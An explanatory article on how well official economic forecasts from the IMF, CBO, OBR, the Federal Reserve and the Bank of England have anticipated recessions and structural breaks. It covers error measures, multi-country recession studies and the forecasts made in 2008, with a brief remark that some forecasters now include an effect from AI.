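# How Well Official Economic Forecasts Have Anticipated Recessions and Structural Breaks, and What the Record Implies for AI Projections

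## Official forecasts and how their accuracy is measured

An economic forecast gives estimates of how fast output will grow, how many people will be out of work, how quickly prices will rise and what interest governments will pay on their debt. Governments, central banks and international bodies publish forecasts on a regular calendar and use them to set budgets, interest rates and the terms of loans. The headline figure is usually growth in real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. Economists judge a forecast by comparing it with the outturn, the result later recorded in official statistics.

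Forecast errors tend to be largest when an economy changes direction or starts to behave differently. This record is relevant to artificial intelligence because some of the same institutions now include an effect from AI in their projections, and a large effect would be a change of this kind.

### Who publishes the forecasts

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, publishes its *World Economic Outlook* twice a year, with growth forecasts for the world and for individual countries. An IMF economist assigned to each country prepares that country's forecasts. The forecasts matter most directly to countries that borrow from the IMF, but other forecasters use them too. Britain's official forecasters, for example, take their world growth forecast from the IMF.

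Central banks forecast to set interest rates. The US Federal Reserve's staff write a forecast, now called the Tealbook, which the public sees only several years later. Members of the Fed's rate-setting committee also submit their own projections four times a year, including the interest rate each thinks appropriate.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the US Congress's nonpartisan budget analyst, forecasts the economy twice a year and uses the result to project the federal budget and estimate what proposed laws would cost (Arnold 2018, *How CBO Produces Its 10-Year Economic Forecast*). In a review of its forecasting record, CBO (2023) estimated that interest rates just 0.1 percentage points above projection for five years would add $107 billion to the deficit.

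Britain set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010 to produce the government's official forecasts independently of ministers. A committee of three is responsible for the forecasts, which are used to judge whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal targets. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, forecasts that the government will meet its main target for 2029-30 by £15 billion, with receipts and spending each reaching about £1.5 trillion by the end of the forecast. It puts the chance of meeting the target at 56 per cent. The law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year.

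Analysts compare official forecasts with private ones. Blue Chip Economic Indicators averages about 50 private forecasts for the United States, Consensus Economics does the same for many countries, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs a quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. Comparing an official forecast with such an average, called a consensus forecast, helps to distinguish one institution's mistake from a development that nobody saw coming. The comparison is not always fair, though. Genberg and Martinez (2014), in *On the Accuracy and Efficiency of IMF Forecasts*, point out that private forecasters take in new information faster than the IMF does, so a consensus forecast published on the same day as the IMF's almost certainly uses more recent data.

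### Building a medium-term forecast

The OBR's *Real GDP growth* (2026) describes models that forecast GDP growth for the current quarter and the next one from monthly output figures and business surveys. Further out, these indicators are little help, and the forecast depends on potential output, the level of production that an economy can sustain without pushing inflation up or down. The output gap is the percentage difference between actual GDP and potential output. A negative gap means that some workers and machines are idle.

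The first step is to estimate the output gap, the difference between GDP and potential output. Nobody can observe potential output, so OBR staff estimate the gap in nine ways, which the OBR's *Potential output and the output gap* (2025) describes. Some methods use a statistical filter, which splits past GDP into a smooth trend and fluctuations around it. Others use surveys that ask firms whether they have spare capacity or trouble recruiting. A known weakness of filters is that the latest movements in GDP pull the estimated trend towards them, so part of a slump can be wrongly counted as a loss of potential output. The committee weighs the nine estimates and settles on one figure. If GDP is 99 and the committee judges the gap to be minus 1 per cent, potential output is 100.

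Then the forecasters project how fast potential output will grow. The OBR adds up separate projections for population, employment, average hours and labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. CBO uses a growth model of the type that the economist Robert Solow introduced in the 1950s. In its simplest form:

growth of potential output = (1 − *a*) × growth of labour + *a* × growth of capital + growth of total factor productivity

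Here *a* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. It cannot be measured directly. According to *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz 2025), CBO bases its long-run productivity growth rate on a weighted average of the past 25 years, then adds the estimated effects of policies or economic changes that depart significantly from that period.

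The last step is to forecast the path from current output back to potential. The OBR generally assumes that the Bank of England will set interest rates to close the gap between them. The committee decides how long this takes, and after that GDP grows at the same rate as potential output. In its October 2026 forecast, the OBR expected potential output to grow by about 1.25 per cent a year and put the gap at minus 1 per cent at the start of 2026. Closing that gap over five years adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, which brings the average close to the 1½ per cent that the OBR published.

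The committee uses judgement at every stage. It chooses among the gap estimates, picks a population projection, overrides the short-term models for events such as an extra bank holiday, and adjusts growth for tax and spending decisions.

Forecasters using this procedure assume that the gap closes and that the economy returns to a trend based largely on past averages, so the later years of the forecast cannot include a recession. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2025) projects growth of 1.9 per cent in 2025 and 1.8 per cent a year from 2026 to 2035, with unemployment steady at 4.4 per cent from 2026. CBO's economists know that the United States has had six recessions since 1980, but they leave the next one out of the forecast because they cannot predict when it will happen.

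Forecasts based on long averages also adjust slowly to a new trend. Suppose that total factor productivity growth drops permanently from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent a year, and that a forecaster uses a 25-year average with equal weights. After five years the average has fallen only to 1.3 per cent. Giving recent years more weight would speed this up, but would also make the forecast react more to temporary changes. *The Missing Link*, from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), a British research institute, attributes the OBR's productivity errors largely to expecting growth to return to its past average, with too little analysis of what was actually happening to productivity.

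There is still a decent case for relying on a long average. Average productivity growth stays stable for long stretches, and when it does, a long average is hard to improve on. CBO has even forecast inflation more accurately over five years than over two, because short-term swings are often harder to predict than the trend.

### Turning points and structural breaks

A turning point is the moment an economy moves from growth to recession or back. The United States reached one in early 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the economy. CBO and the private forecasters had completed their annual forecasts that January.

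A structural break is a lasting change in how the economy behaves. For example, American labour productivity grew an average of 2.8 per cent a year in the quarter-century before 1974 but only about 1.5 per cent a year from then until the mid-1990s. Most forecasters in the 1970s expected the old rate to return, and their growth forecasts for the late 1970s were too high.

A missed turning point usually produces one or two very large forecast errors, which are obvious within a year or so. A missed structural break can instead produce a run of modest errors in the same direction, and it may take several years before anyone can tell the new trend from bad luck.

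### What a forecast is conditional on

Official forecasts rest on required assumptions about policy, so they can differ from what the forecasters expect to happen. CBO has to assume that current law will generally stay as it is, including changes already scheduled. Betz gives the example of the deduction for state and local taxes, which Congress capped at $40,000 for 2025, with the cap falling to $10,000 after 2029. CBO's forecast includes the economic effect of the lower cap, whether or not anyone expects Congress to let it take effect. The president's forecasters assume that Congress will adopt the president's budget, while private forecasters choose their own policy assumptions.

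This can distort comparisons. In early 2009 the Blue Chip growth forecasts reflected an expected stimulus package. CBO could not include the stimulus because Congress did not pass it until February, shortly after CBO had published its forecast.

The OBR's forecasts are conditional on the government's stated policy at the time and on there being no new shocks, good or bad. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) acknowledges that policy usually changes afterwards and that shocks are inevitable and often large. The OBR also takes energy prices and interest rates from financial markets. Its October 2026 economy forecast used market prices from the ten working days to 19 August, but oil and gas futures had risen well above those prices by the time the OBR finished the document in late October. An error in such a forecast may therefore come from a failed assumption rather than a poor understanding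 of the economy. Learning from the error requires separating the two, which is seldom easy.

Forecasters also differ in which outcome they publish. CBO and the OBR aim for the middle of the range of possible outcomes, while the Federal Reserve's recent forecasts give the most likely one. If ten equally likely figures for next year's growth were 2, 2, 2, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0, −1 and −3 per cent, the most likely result would be 2 per cent and the middle would be 1.25 per cent, halfway between the fifth and sixth figures. The economy shrinks in two of the ten cases, yet neither forecast would show a recession. A forecaster who publishes the middle will show falling output only when a fall is more likely than not.

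For this reason several institutions publish probabilities next to the central forecast, the single path they present as their main projection. In its central forecast the OBR expects growth of about 1 per cent in 2027, and it puts the chance that the economy contracts at one in five. The OBR derives that probability from the spread of its past errors, so the figure does not reflect whether the present is more uncertain than usual. The Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025) reports the panel members' own probabilities that growth and unemployment will fall within given ranges.

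### Measuring the errors

A forecast error is the forecast minus the outturn, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. CBO forecast in January 2017 that growth would average 2.2 per cent over two years; it averaged 2.6 per cent, an error of −0.4 points. (Genberg and Martinez subtract the other way round.) Four measures come up again and again:

- The average error is the mean of the errors. It shows whether forecasts lean too high or too low, and misses in opposite directions cancel out.
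- The average absolute error ignores the signs and gives the typical size of a miss.
- The root mean square error squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives large misses extra weight.
- The naive forecast is a simple rule, such as "next year will match the recent average", and a forecaster who cannot beat it has added nothing.

Here is an invented series of five annual growth forecasts, with a recession in year 3. The naive rule is to forecast 2.0 per cent growth every year, the average for the years before the series began.

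| Year | Forecast | Outturn | Error | Error of naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | −2.0 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

The forecaster's errors add up to 3.8, so the average error is 3.8 ÷ 5 = 0.76. Without the signs, they add up to 5.2, so the average absolute error is 1.04. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09, 16, 0.25 and 0.04. Their average is 3.28, and its square root is 1.81.

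| Measure (percentage points) | Forecaster, all years | Naive, all years | Forecaster, without year 3 | Naive, without year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.76 | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Average absolute error | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Root mean square error | 1.81 | 1.87 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

In the four ordinary years, this forecaster's root mean square error is about half that of the naive rule. Including the recession in Year 3, which accounts for 97 per cent of the squared error, shrinks the advantage to 3 per cent. The forecaster also appears optimistic, with an average error of 0.76, although the other four forecasts show no bias in either direction. CBO's rule of thumb is that an average error of at least 0.3 times the root mean square error signals substantial bias. The ratio here is 0.42 because of the recession year. Genberg and Martinez suspect that the IMF's apparent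 optimism also comes mostly from the difficulty of predicting recessions.

When bias is that large, CBO measures uncertainty with the two-thirds spread, the range that remains after dropping the largest and smallest sixths of the errors. This range is a sensible guide to ordinary years but a poor one to recessions, since the dropped errors are often the ones recessions caused.

Official forecasts can be less accurate than a naive rule. Genberg and Martinez cite a 1990 study by Arora and Smyth in which the IMF's forecasts for six groups of developing economies did worse than a random walk, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one. They also describe a test of efficiency, meaning whether forecasters used all the information they had. If last year's error helps to predict this year's, the forecasters seem to have ignored something. The economist Jon Faust objects that this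 test is too harsh when the economy is changing, because a run of similar errors may show that forecasters are learning about a new trend as the data arrive.

### The outturn changes too

Statistical agencies revise their figures for years as fuller data come in and definitions change, so the size of a forecast error depends on when it is measured. In 1999 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis began to count software purchases as investment and changed how it measured some prices. Largely as a result, its estimate of average growth from 1992 to 1998 rose by 0.4 percentage points a year, and a forecast that had been exactly right under the old definitions now looked too low. Early figures that are later revised also mislead forecasters as they work, most seriously in downturns. In 2008 the first US figures badly understated the fall in output.

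Economic data are revised over time, so evaluators have to choose which vintage to compare forecasts with. CBO uses the latest available data, which gives its two-year growth forecasts a root mean square error of 1.3 percentage points; figures from just after each forecast period ended would give 1.2. The OBR's 2026 evaluation took its economic outturns from a single statistical release, dated 12 February 2026. Early data are fairer to forecasters, who were trying to predict the statistics of the day, but later data usually describe the economy better.

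Official figures can even leave doubt about whether the economy grew or shrank. American GDP fell at an annual rate of 0.6 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. Gross domestic income, which adds up everything that people and firms earn and should in principle equal GDP, rose at a rate of 1.0 per cent in the same quarter. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) uses the gap to argue that output may not have fallen. An administration has an interest in that reading, but the two measures did grow at nearly the same pace over the first three quarters of the year, 2.5 and 2.4 per cent. Estimates of potential output cannot be verified even with hindsight, as the OBR acknowledges.

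## How often recessions were forecast, across many countries

Forecasters rarely predict a recession before the year in which it happens. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with actual growth in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counted any calendar year in which real GDP fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 12 per cent of the total. In April of the year before, the consensus of private forecasters showed falling output in only five of the 153. All five date from 2008 or later, so the consensus had missed all 70 recessions between 1992 and 2007.

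Counting recessions by calendar year leaves out the American recession of 2001, because GDP still grew over the year as a whole. It also counts Greece's downturn six times, once for each year from 2008 to 2013. Forty of the 153 recessions happened in 2009, so together they provide fewer than 153 separate tests of forecasters. The dating method does not seem to change the result, though, since Hites Ahir and Loungani reported on the economics site VoxEU in 2014 that quarterly figures lead to the same conclusion.

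### How the forecasts changed month by month

Consensus Economics publishes 24 monthly forecasts of each year's growth, from January of the year before to December of the year itself. In years that became recessions, the first forecasts were about the same as in other years, near 3 per cent for advanced economies and 4.5 per cent for emerging ones. Around the middle of the year before, the forecasts began to fall below their usual path. Forecasters then kept cutting them, by too little each time, and the average forecast matched actual growth only around December of the recession year. For Argentina in 2001, the forecasts started at growth of about 4 per cent and ended at a fall of about 4 per cent.

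The IMF publishes its main forecasts in April and October, so An and colleagues compared the two sources at those dates.

| Forecast made in | Recessions missed, consensus | Recessions missed, IMF | Average error in recession years, consensus | Average error in recession years, IMF | False alarms, consensus | False alarms, IMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 147 | 5.85 | 5.85 | 8 | 14 |
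| October of the year before | 139 | 136 | 4.82 | 5.15 | 18 | 11 |
| April of the recession year | 69 | 72 | 2.01 | 1.94 | 27 | 24 |
| October of the recession year | 35 | 40 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 33 | 27 |

Errors are in percentage points, and there are 153 recession years and 1,153 others.

Between April and October of the year before the recession, forecasters lowered the consensus forecast in 134 of the 153 cases, but it still showed growth in 139. Even in October of the recession year, it showed growth in 35. Part of the difficulty is knowing the current state of the economy. In late August 1990, a month after a US recession had started, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told colleagues that people who thought one had already started were almost certainly wrong.

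Private and official forecasters did about equally badly, and their errors across all years have a correlation above 0.9. An and colleagues also compared the accuracy of forecasts made in October for the following year. The private consensus was more accurate in 47 countries and the IMF in 16, but the difference was statistically significant in only 14 of the 47 and 3 of the 16. A few weeks of extra news may explain much of the gap. When the IMF's evaluators compared autumn forecasts, the IMF was slightly more accurate than the September consensus but less accurate than the October one.

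### The IMF's record since 1988

In February 2019, Andrew Brigden, chief economist at Fathom Consulting in London, used every edition of the *World Economic Outlook* since 1988 to count 469 recessions in 194 countries. The IMF had forecast four of them by the spring of the year before: Equatorial Guinea in 2010 and 2015, Papua New Guinea in 1997 and Nauru in 2018. Adding the autumn forecasts raises the total to 13, including Germany, Iceland and Spain for 2009 and Portugal for 2011. In the spring before a recession in a major economy, the median IMF forecast was for growth of 2.7 per cent.

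The IMF's forecasts improved slowly once a recession year began. According to Bloomberg's *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019), by the spring of the recession year the IMF was projecting 111 slumps, fewer than a quarter of the number that happened. For advanced economies, Brigden found that the IMF had spotted 41 per cent of recessions by that spring and 66 per cent by the autumn.

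An and colleagues found that the IMF foresaw six recessions by the previous April in 63 countries, while Brigden found four in 194. The counts probably differ because An and colleagues counted every year of a long slump separately, and the second year is a little easier to foresee than the first. Brigden probably counted each unbroken slump as one recession. An and Loungani (2020) did so in *There Will Be Growth in the Spring* and found 436 between 1990 and 2019, close to Brigden's total number of recessions.

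All these counts stop before the pandemic. Including 2020 would add many recessions that nobody could have predicted in April 2019 but that forecasters recognised quickly. In April 2020 the IMF already expected output to fall that year in all seven of the largest advanced economies.

### Forecasting the end of a recession

An and Loungani examined what the IMF forecast for the following year once a recession had begun. Of the 436 recessions, 291 ended within a year and 145 continued into a second. In April of the first year, the IMF correctly forecast a return to growth in 269 of the 291 short recessions, but it also wrongly forecast one in 132 of the 145 that continued.

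That makes 282 correct calls out of 436, or 65 per cent. A rule that growth always returns the next year would have been right 291 times, or 67 per cent. By October of the first year, the IMF was right 298 times, seven more than the rule. By October of the second year, it was still forecasting growth for that year in 61 of the 145 countries where output was falling.

When the IMF wrongly forecast a recovery in April, growth averaged 8.4 percentage points below its forecast, and 5.5 points below in advanced economies. Among the 151 recessions that both sources cover, consensus forecasts in April predicted one of the 42 second-year recessions, and IMF forecasts predicted six.

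Forecasting a recovery is sensible because most recessions are short. In April 2020, both the IMF and the consensus predicted growth in 2021 for all 12 of the large economies that An and Loungani list, and all 12 grew. But forecasters showed almost no ability to identify the recessions that would last longer, and governments can suffer when they plan on a quick recovery. An and Loungani point to 2010, when many advanced economies tightened their budgets, relying on forecasts of a robust recovery that turned out weak.

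CBO describes a related problem in the United States. Until the early 1990s the economy usually grew fast for several quarters after a recession. Recoveries have since been much slower, and forecasters who expected the old pattern overestimated growth.

### How much recessions affect overall accuracy

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Quality of IMF Forecasts* (2014) separates recession years from other years between 1991 and 2011, for the IMF's whole membership. These are the median errors of forecasts made in the spring for the following year:

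| Country group | All years | Recession years | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 0.29 | 6.27 | 0.00 |
| Advanced | 0.30 | 4.14 | 0.00 |
| Low-income | 0.50 | 7.03 | 0.11 |

The IMF's forecasts look optimistic overall largely because of the recession years. However, sorting years by how they turned out exaggerates the contrast between recessions and other years, because even a forecaster who used all the available information would be too high, on average, in years that ended badly. The errors in recession years show how much recessions reduce accuracy, but not how much better anyone could have done.

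Despite this record, three-quarters of the government officials who answered the office's survey thought the IMF's growth forecasts for their own country were about right, as did half of the respondents at global financial institutions.

The IMF's longer-range growth forecasts have tended to be too high even when the sample excludes the global recession. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examined forecasts for 2004 to 2017 made up to five years ahead. Its main results exclude 2009 and years of major natural disaster or cross-border conflict, which were considered unpredictable. Forecasts for the current and next year showed little bias. In the median country, forecasts were too high by about 0.3 percentage points two years ahead and about 0.5 points three to five years ahead. In a quarter of countries, the longer forecasts were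 more than a point too high.

They also compared the IMF with a naive forecast, the average of a country's past growth as known at the time, using this ratio:

*U* = sum of the IMF's squared errors ÷ sum of the naive forecast's squared errors

If *U* is below 1, the IMF's forecasts were more accurate than the naive forecast. For forecasts made in the spring for the same year, *U* was below about 0.6 in three-quarters of countries. For forecasts three to five years ahead, the median was only slightly below 1, so the naive forecast beat the IMF in close to half of all countries. In the typical advanced economy, the naive forecast was already about as accurate as the IMF's forecast made in the spring of the year before.

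Celasun and colleagues link the long-range errors in advanced economies to growth that stayed unexpectedly weak after the financial crisis, partly because of the euro area's debt crisis. That looks more like a missed structural break than a missed turning point. Leaving out 2009 also makes the record look better. When 2009 is included, spring forecasts for the next year or further ahead were less accurate in 2004–17 than in 1990–2003 for most advanced economies.

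In the United States, CBO also found larger errors around recessions. It compared two-year forecasts published near the peaks before recessions (in 1981, 1990, 2001, 2008 and 2020) with those from all other years. For most of the variables it examined, including growth and unemployment, the forecasts made near peaks had a larger root mean square error. This was true of CBO, the administration and the Blue Chip consensus, although the three make different assumptions about policy.

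### Asking for probabilities instead

The Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters also asks its panel for the probability that GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, assessed the calibration and discrimination of the panel's average probabilities that GDP would fall, for 195 quarters between 1971 and 2019. GDP fell in 16 per cent of those quarters. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, GDP falls in about 20 per cent of the quarters given a 20 per cent chance. They discriminate well if they are higher before quarters in which GDP falls than before other quarters. A forecaster who gave a 16 per cent chance every quarter would be perfectly calibrated but would not discriminate at all.

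The panel's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated at every horizon, but their ability to distinguish recessions from other periods fell steeply as the horizon lengthened. Four quarters ahead, they had virtually none.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts by averaging the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if GDP fell and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. For 61 quarters between 1972 and 2006, the panel's score worsened from 0.118 one quarter ahead to 0.144 two quarters ahead and 0.177 four quarters ahead. Four quarters ahead, the panel did no better than a constant forecast of 23 per cent, the share of those quarters in which GDP fell, which also scores 0.177. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody knew that share in advance.

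### Why forecasters miss recessions

An and colleagues lean towards a lack of information over a lack of incentives as the explanation, but they do not settle the question. The evidence above allows a rough test of the main explanations.

Some recessions begin with events that forecasters could not have anticipated, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 or the pandemic, but such events do not seem to fully explain why forecasts miss recessions. When An and colleagues excluded recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, they found nearly the same pattern in the rest. Forecast errors are larger after crises, however. *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?* (Loungani and Tamirisa, 2009) covers 78 countries from 1989 to 2008. In advanced economies, growth forecasts for recessions in the year after a banking crisis were 3.0 percentage points too high, compared with 1.3 points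 for recessions in general, though the sample included only five banking crises in those economies.

Forecasters also miss booms. An and colleagues identified 175 cases in which a country's growth for the year exceeded its average by more than one standard deviation, a measure of how much its growth usually varies. Even in December of those years, forecasts of that year's growth were about 1.5 percentage points too low. Forecasting models tend to predict a return to trend, so they seldom predict large moves in either direction. Because forecasters miss booms too, a lack of information seems a better explanation for their errors than a fear of bad news.

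Another possibility is that forecasters have the information but use it too slowly. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1987 that people spread their response to good or bad news over several revisions. If they used news fully at once, one revision would not help to predict the next. An and colleagues found that one revision does help to predict the next. When forecasters cut the consensus forecast by one point between October and the following April, they typically cut it by another 0.35 points by the next October. For IMF forecasts, the further cut was 0.21 points.

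In recession years, though, the consensus figure dropped to about 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In an earlier sample, Loungani and Tamirisa found that forecasters still revised slowly in recessions. Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, study more than 150 countries and over ten economic variables. They find that IMF forecasts generally overreact to news, but less so to bad news, and come closer to using information efficiently in downturns. They explain this with a model in which forecasters' attentiveness depends on the state of the economy. The two more recent studies disagree about ordinary years but agree that forecasters use information better when the economy is weak.

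Slow revision is also too small an effect to account for the misses. Between April and October of the year before a recession, the average consensus error fell by about one point, to 4.82. If another 0.35 points of revision was predictable at that stage and forecasters had made it immediately, the error would still have been about 4.5. This is an extrapolation, because the test covers only revisions made after that October, but the true effect would have to be many times larger for those forecasts to have predicted a recession.

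The Independent Evaluation Office gives more weight to the IMF's working habits. Reviewers compare each country economist's forecast with other forecasters' figures, and the economist has to justify any difference, so staying near the consensus is easier. The office had earlier reported a view inside the IMF that strong dissent could "ruin one's career". Such herding would explain why official and private errors are so similar, but so would everyone's use of the same data. The Philadelphia Fed's survey is a partial test of the herding explanation because it identifies panel members only by number, so they risk little embarrassment by departing from the consensus. The probabilities they gave were still no use four quarters ahead.

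Forecasters may also fear a false alarm more than a miss. Loungani told Bloomberg that missing a recession rarely ends an economist's career, and the Independent Evaluation Office adds that an IMF recession forecast could help to bring on the recession. Forecasters who held back for these reasons would predict a recession only when they were nearly certain, so most of their predictions would come true. But most of the recessions predicted a year ahead did not occur. Consensus forecasts made in April of the year before predicted 13 recessions, of which five occurred. In Brigden's count, the IMF's spring forecasts predicted 28, of which four occurred. These numbers are small, but they give no sign that forecasters withheld reliable warnings.

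Forecasters' caution may matter more once the recession year has begun. By April of that year, the consensus had forecast 111 recessions, of which 84 occurred, and had missed another 69. Since most of its recession forecasts were right, forecasters could perhaps have made more of them.

A central forecast may leave out a recession that the forecaster considers quite possible, because growth is still more likely. The errors are consistent with this. Recessions occurred in 12 per cent of years, and forecasts for those years were too high by an average of 5.85 percentage points. For the errors to average zero overall, forecasts for all other years would have to be about 0.8 points too low. The Independent Evaluation Office found a median error of zero in those other years, so forecasters were not lowering their forecasts to allow for the risk of recession.

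If forecasters saw recessions coming but left them out of the central forecast, the recession probabilities they gave in surveys would rise beforehand. The probabilities did rise in forecasts made one quarter ahead, but not in those made four quarters ahead. Publishing the likeliest path therefore hides some useful knowledge about the next few months but very little about the next year. The historical frequency of recessions is about as good a guide to the risk a year ahead as the forecasters' own probabilities.

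## The 2008 financial crisis in central bank and IMF forecasts

American house prices peaked in 2006, and over the next year borrowers defaulted in rising numbers on subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit records. By early 2008 many advanced economies were slowing. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, lenders around the world cut back sharply on lending, and output fell across the major economies. Officials at the Federal Reserve and the IMF expected little of this, even a few days before Lehman failed, according to the institutions' published records.

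The table shows forecasts of US growth, in per cent, from the fourth quarter of the previous year to the fourth quarter of the year being forecast. The Board staff are the Federal Reserve's economists in Washington, and the New York Fed's economists prepare a separate forecast. The committee ranges leave out the three highest and three lowest individual projections.

| Forecast made in | Forecaster | Growth in 2008 | Growth in 2009 |
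|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | New York Fed staff | 2.6 | |
| April 2008 | Board staff | about 0.2 | 2.8 |
| April 2008 | Fed committee | 0.3 to 1.2 | 2.0 to 2.8 |
| June 2008 | Board staff | about 1 | 2.4 |
| June 2008 | Fed committee | 1.0 to 1.6 | 2.0 to 2.8 |
| September 2008 | New York Fed staff | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| October 2008 | Fed committee | 0.0 to 0.3 | −0.2 to 1.1 |
| Outturn | | −3.3 (2011 estimate) | close to 0 |

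The 2009 outturn looks mild only because output fell in the first half of the year and recovered in the second.

### Spring 2007 to spring 2008

In April 2007 the IMF forecast that world growth would stay strong and judged that the risks had declined since the previous September, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). Its staff raised their growth forecast in July, although mortgage defaults had by then caused several hedge funds and mortgage companies to fail. The IMF first warned in October that financial turmoil could derail the outlook, but it still believed that the largest banks could withstand severe stress.

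That same month the New York Fed's economists forecast growth of 2.6 per cent for 2008. Potter (2011), in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, reviewed the bank's record and put actual growth at −3.3 per cent, 5.9 percentage points below the forecast. Based on forecast errors from 1986 to 2006, growth had about a 70 per cent chance of falling between 1.3 and 3.9 per cent.

By the end of April 2008 the Fed had cut its main interest rate from 5.25 to 2 per cent, and the government had supported the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns. The Fed's Board staff now expected a mild recession, with output falling at an annual rate of 1.4 per cent in the second quarter. The IMF estimated that financial firms could lose up to $1 trillion, and senior officials in some advanced economies called the figure alarmist.

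Even these gloomier forecasts greatly underestimated unemployment. The New York Fed's April forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 was 4.4 percentage points too low, or more than six million people. If forecast errors followed a bell curve with the spread implied by the record of the calm years, an error that large would have a probability of about one in a billion. Potter calls the bell-curve assumption erroneous.

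### The summer of 2008

The American forecasts for 2008 then became more optimistic. In a late-June presentation in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008), the Board staff raised their figure for second-quarter growth from −1.4 to 1.7 per cent. Consumers were buying more goods than the staff had expected, and private employers were cutting about 70,000 jobs a month, half as many as the staff had forecast in April. But the University of Michigan's index of consumer confidence had dropped from 96.9 in January 2007 to 56.7.

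The Federal Reserve (2008) reported in July that members of its rate-setting committee had also raised their growth projections for 2008, although a significant majority thought growth was more likely to fall short of them than to exceed them. Many officials were more worried about inflation, since oil had reached $136 a barrel. The Board staff expected the Bank of England to raise its interest rate from 5 to 5.5 per cent, but by March 2009 the Bank had cut it to 0.5 per cent.

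In the summer of 2008, IMF managers announced that the United States had avoided a hard landing. On 2 September, Elmeskov (2008) judged in *What is the economic outlook for OECD countries?* that banks seemed to have recorded most of their losses on subprime securities. Elmeskov was then acting head of economics at the OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries. CBO's *The Economic Outlook* (2008), published the same month, forecast average growth of 1.5 per cent in 2008 and 1.1 per cent in 2009. CBO's economists were still unsure whether the slowdown would count as a recession. In December, the committee of academic economists that dates American recessions announced that one had begun a year earlier.

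### September 2008 to spring 2009

The New York Fed's economists finished their next briefing, the *FRBNY Blackbook* (2008), on 12 September, three days before Lehman filed for bankruptcy. They forecast 2 per cent growth for 2009, with a 70 per cent chance that it would be between −0.6 and 3.2 per cent. The Board staff's equivalent range was 0.5 to 3.7 per cent.

The New York economists gave a probability of nearly 40 per cent to a scenario they called "Credit Crunch", in which financial distress held back growth. They still recommended keeping the interest rate at 2 per cent until early 2009 and then raising it to 3 per cent by the end of that year if the risk of a severe recession had receded.

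On 16 September, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, Fed chair Ben Bernanke opened the committee's meeting by reporting severe market stress and growing concern about the insurer AIG, according to the transcript in Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released*. The committee left the rate at 2 per cent and predicted, in the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008), that its earlier rate cuts would help to promote moderate growth over time.

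Six weeks later, the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2008) raised the committee's range for unemployment at the end of 2009 from 5.3–5.8 per cent to 7.1–7.6 per cent. The actual rate was about 10 per cent. Output fell by about 5 per cent over the recession's four worst quarters, and until November 2008 the New York Fed's economists put the chance of a slump that deep at 15 per cent or less.

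Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who advised the New York Fed, then pointed out that American share prices had fallen about as far as they had in other countries before depressions. When the staff included this relationship in their calculation, the estimated odds of a recession as deep as the actual one rose to about 50 per cent. By February 2009 the Federal Reserve (2009) was telling Congress to expect another sizeable fall in output in the first quarter.

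### The Bank of England

In August 2008 the Bank of England projected a sharp slowdown in British growth, but financial markets at the time priced in only one or two quarter-point interest rate cuts over the following year. The Bank's governing body, the Court, later asked David Stockton, a former research director at the Federal Reserve, to examine its forecasts. Stockton (2012), in *Review of the Monetary Policy Committee's Forecasting Capability*, compared the Bank's forecasts of growth a year ahead with the average of about 25 private ones:

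| Percentage points | Bank of England | Private consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error before mid-2007 | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| Root mean square error from mid-2007 | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| Average error before mid-2007 | −0.56 | −0.74 |
| Average error from mid-2007 | 2.27 | 1.61 |

Before the crisis, the Bank's forecasts were slightly more accurate than the consensus. Afterwards they were somewhat less accurate and more optimistic. The later figures run into 2012, so they cover both the recession and a recovery that fell short of almost every forecast, partly because of weak productivity.

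The table uses the Bank's single most likely figure. Using the average of its full range of possible outcomes reduces the error slightly, from 2.27 points to 1.91. The Bank's committee had therefore allowed for some extra risk of bad results, but only by about a third of a point. The Bank's probabilities were also poorly calibrated, because from August 2007 the actual results clustered in the bottom fifth of the range.

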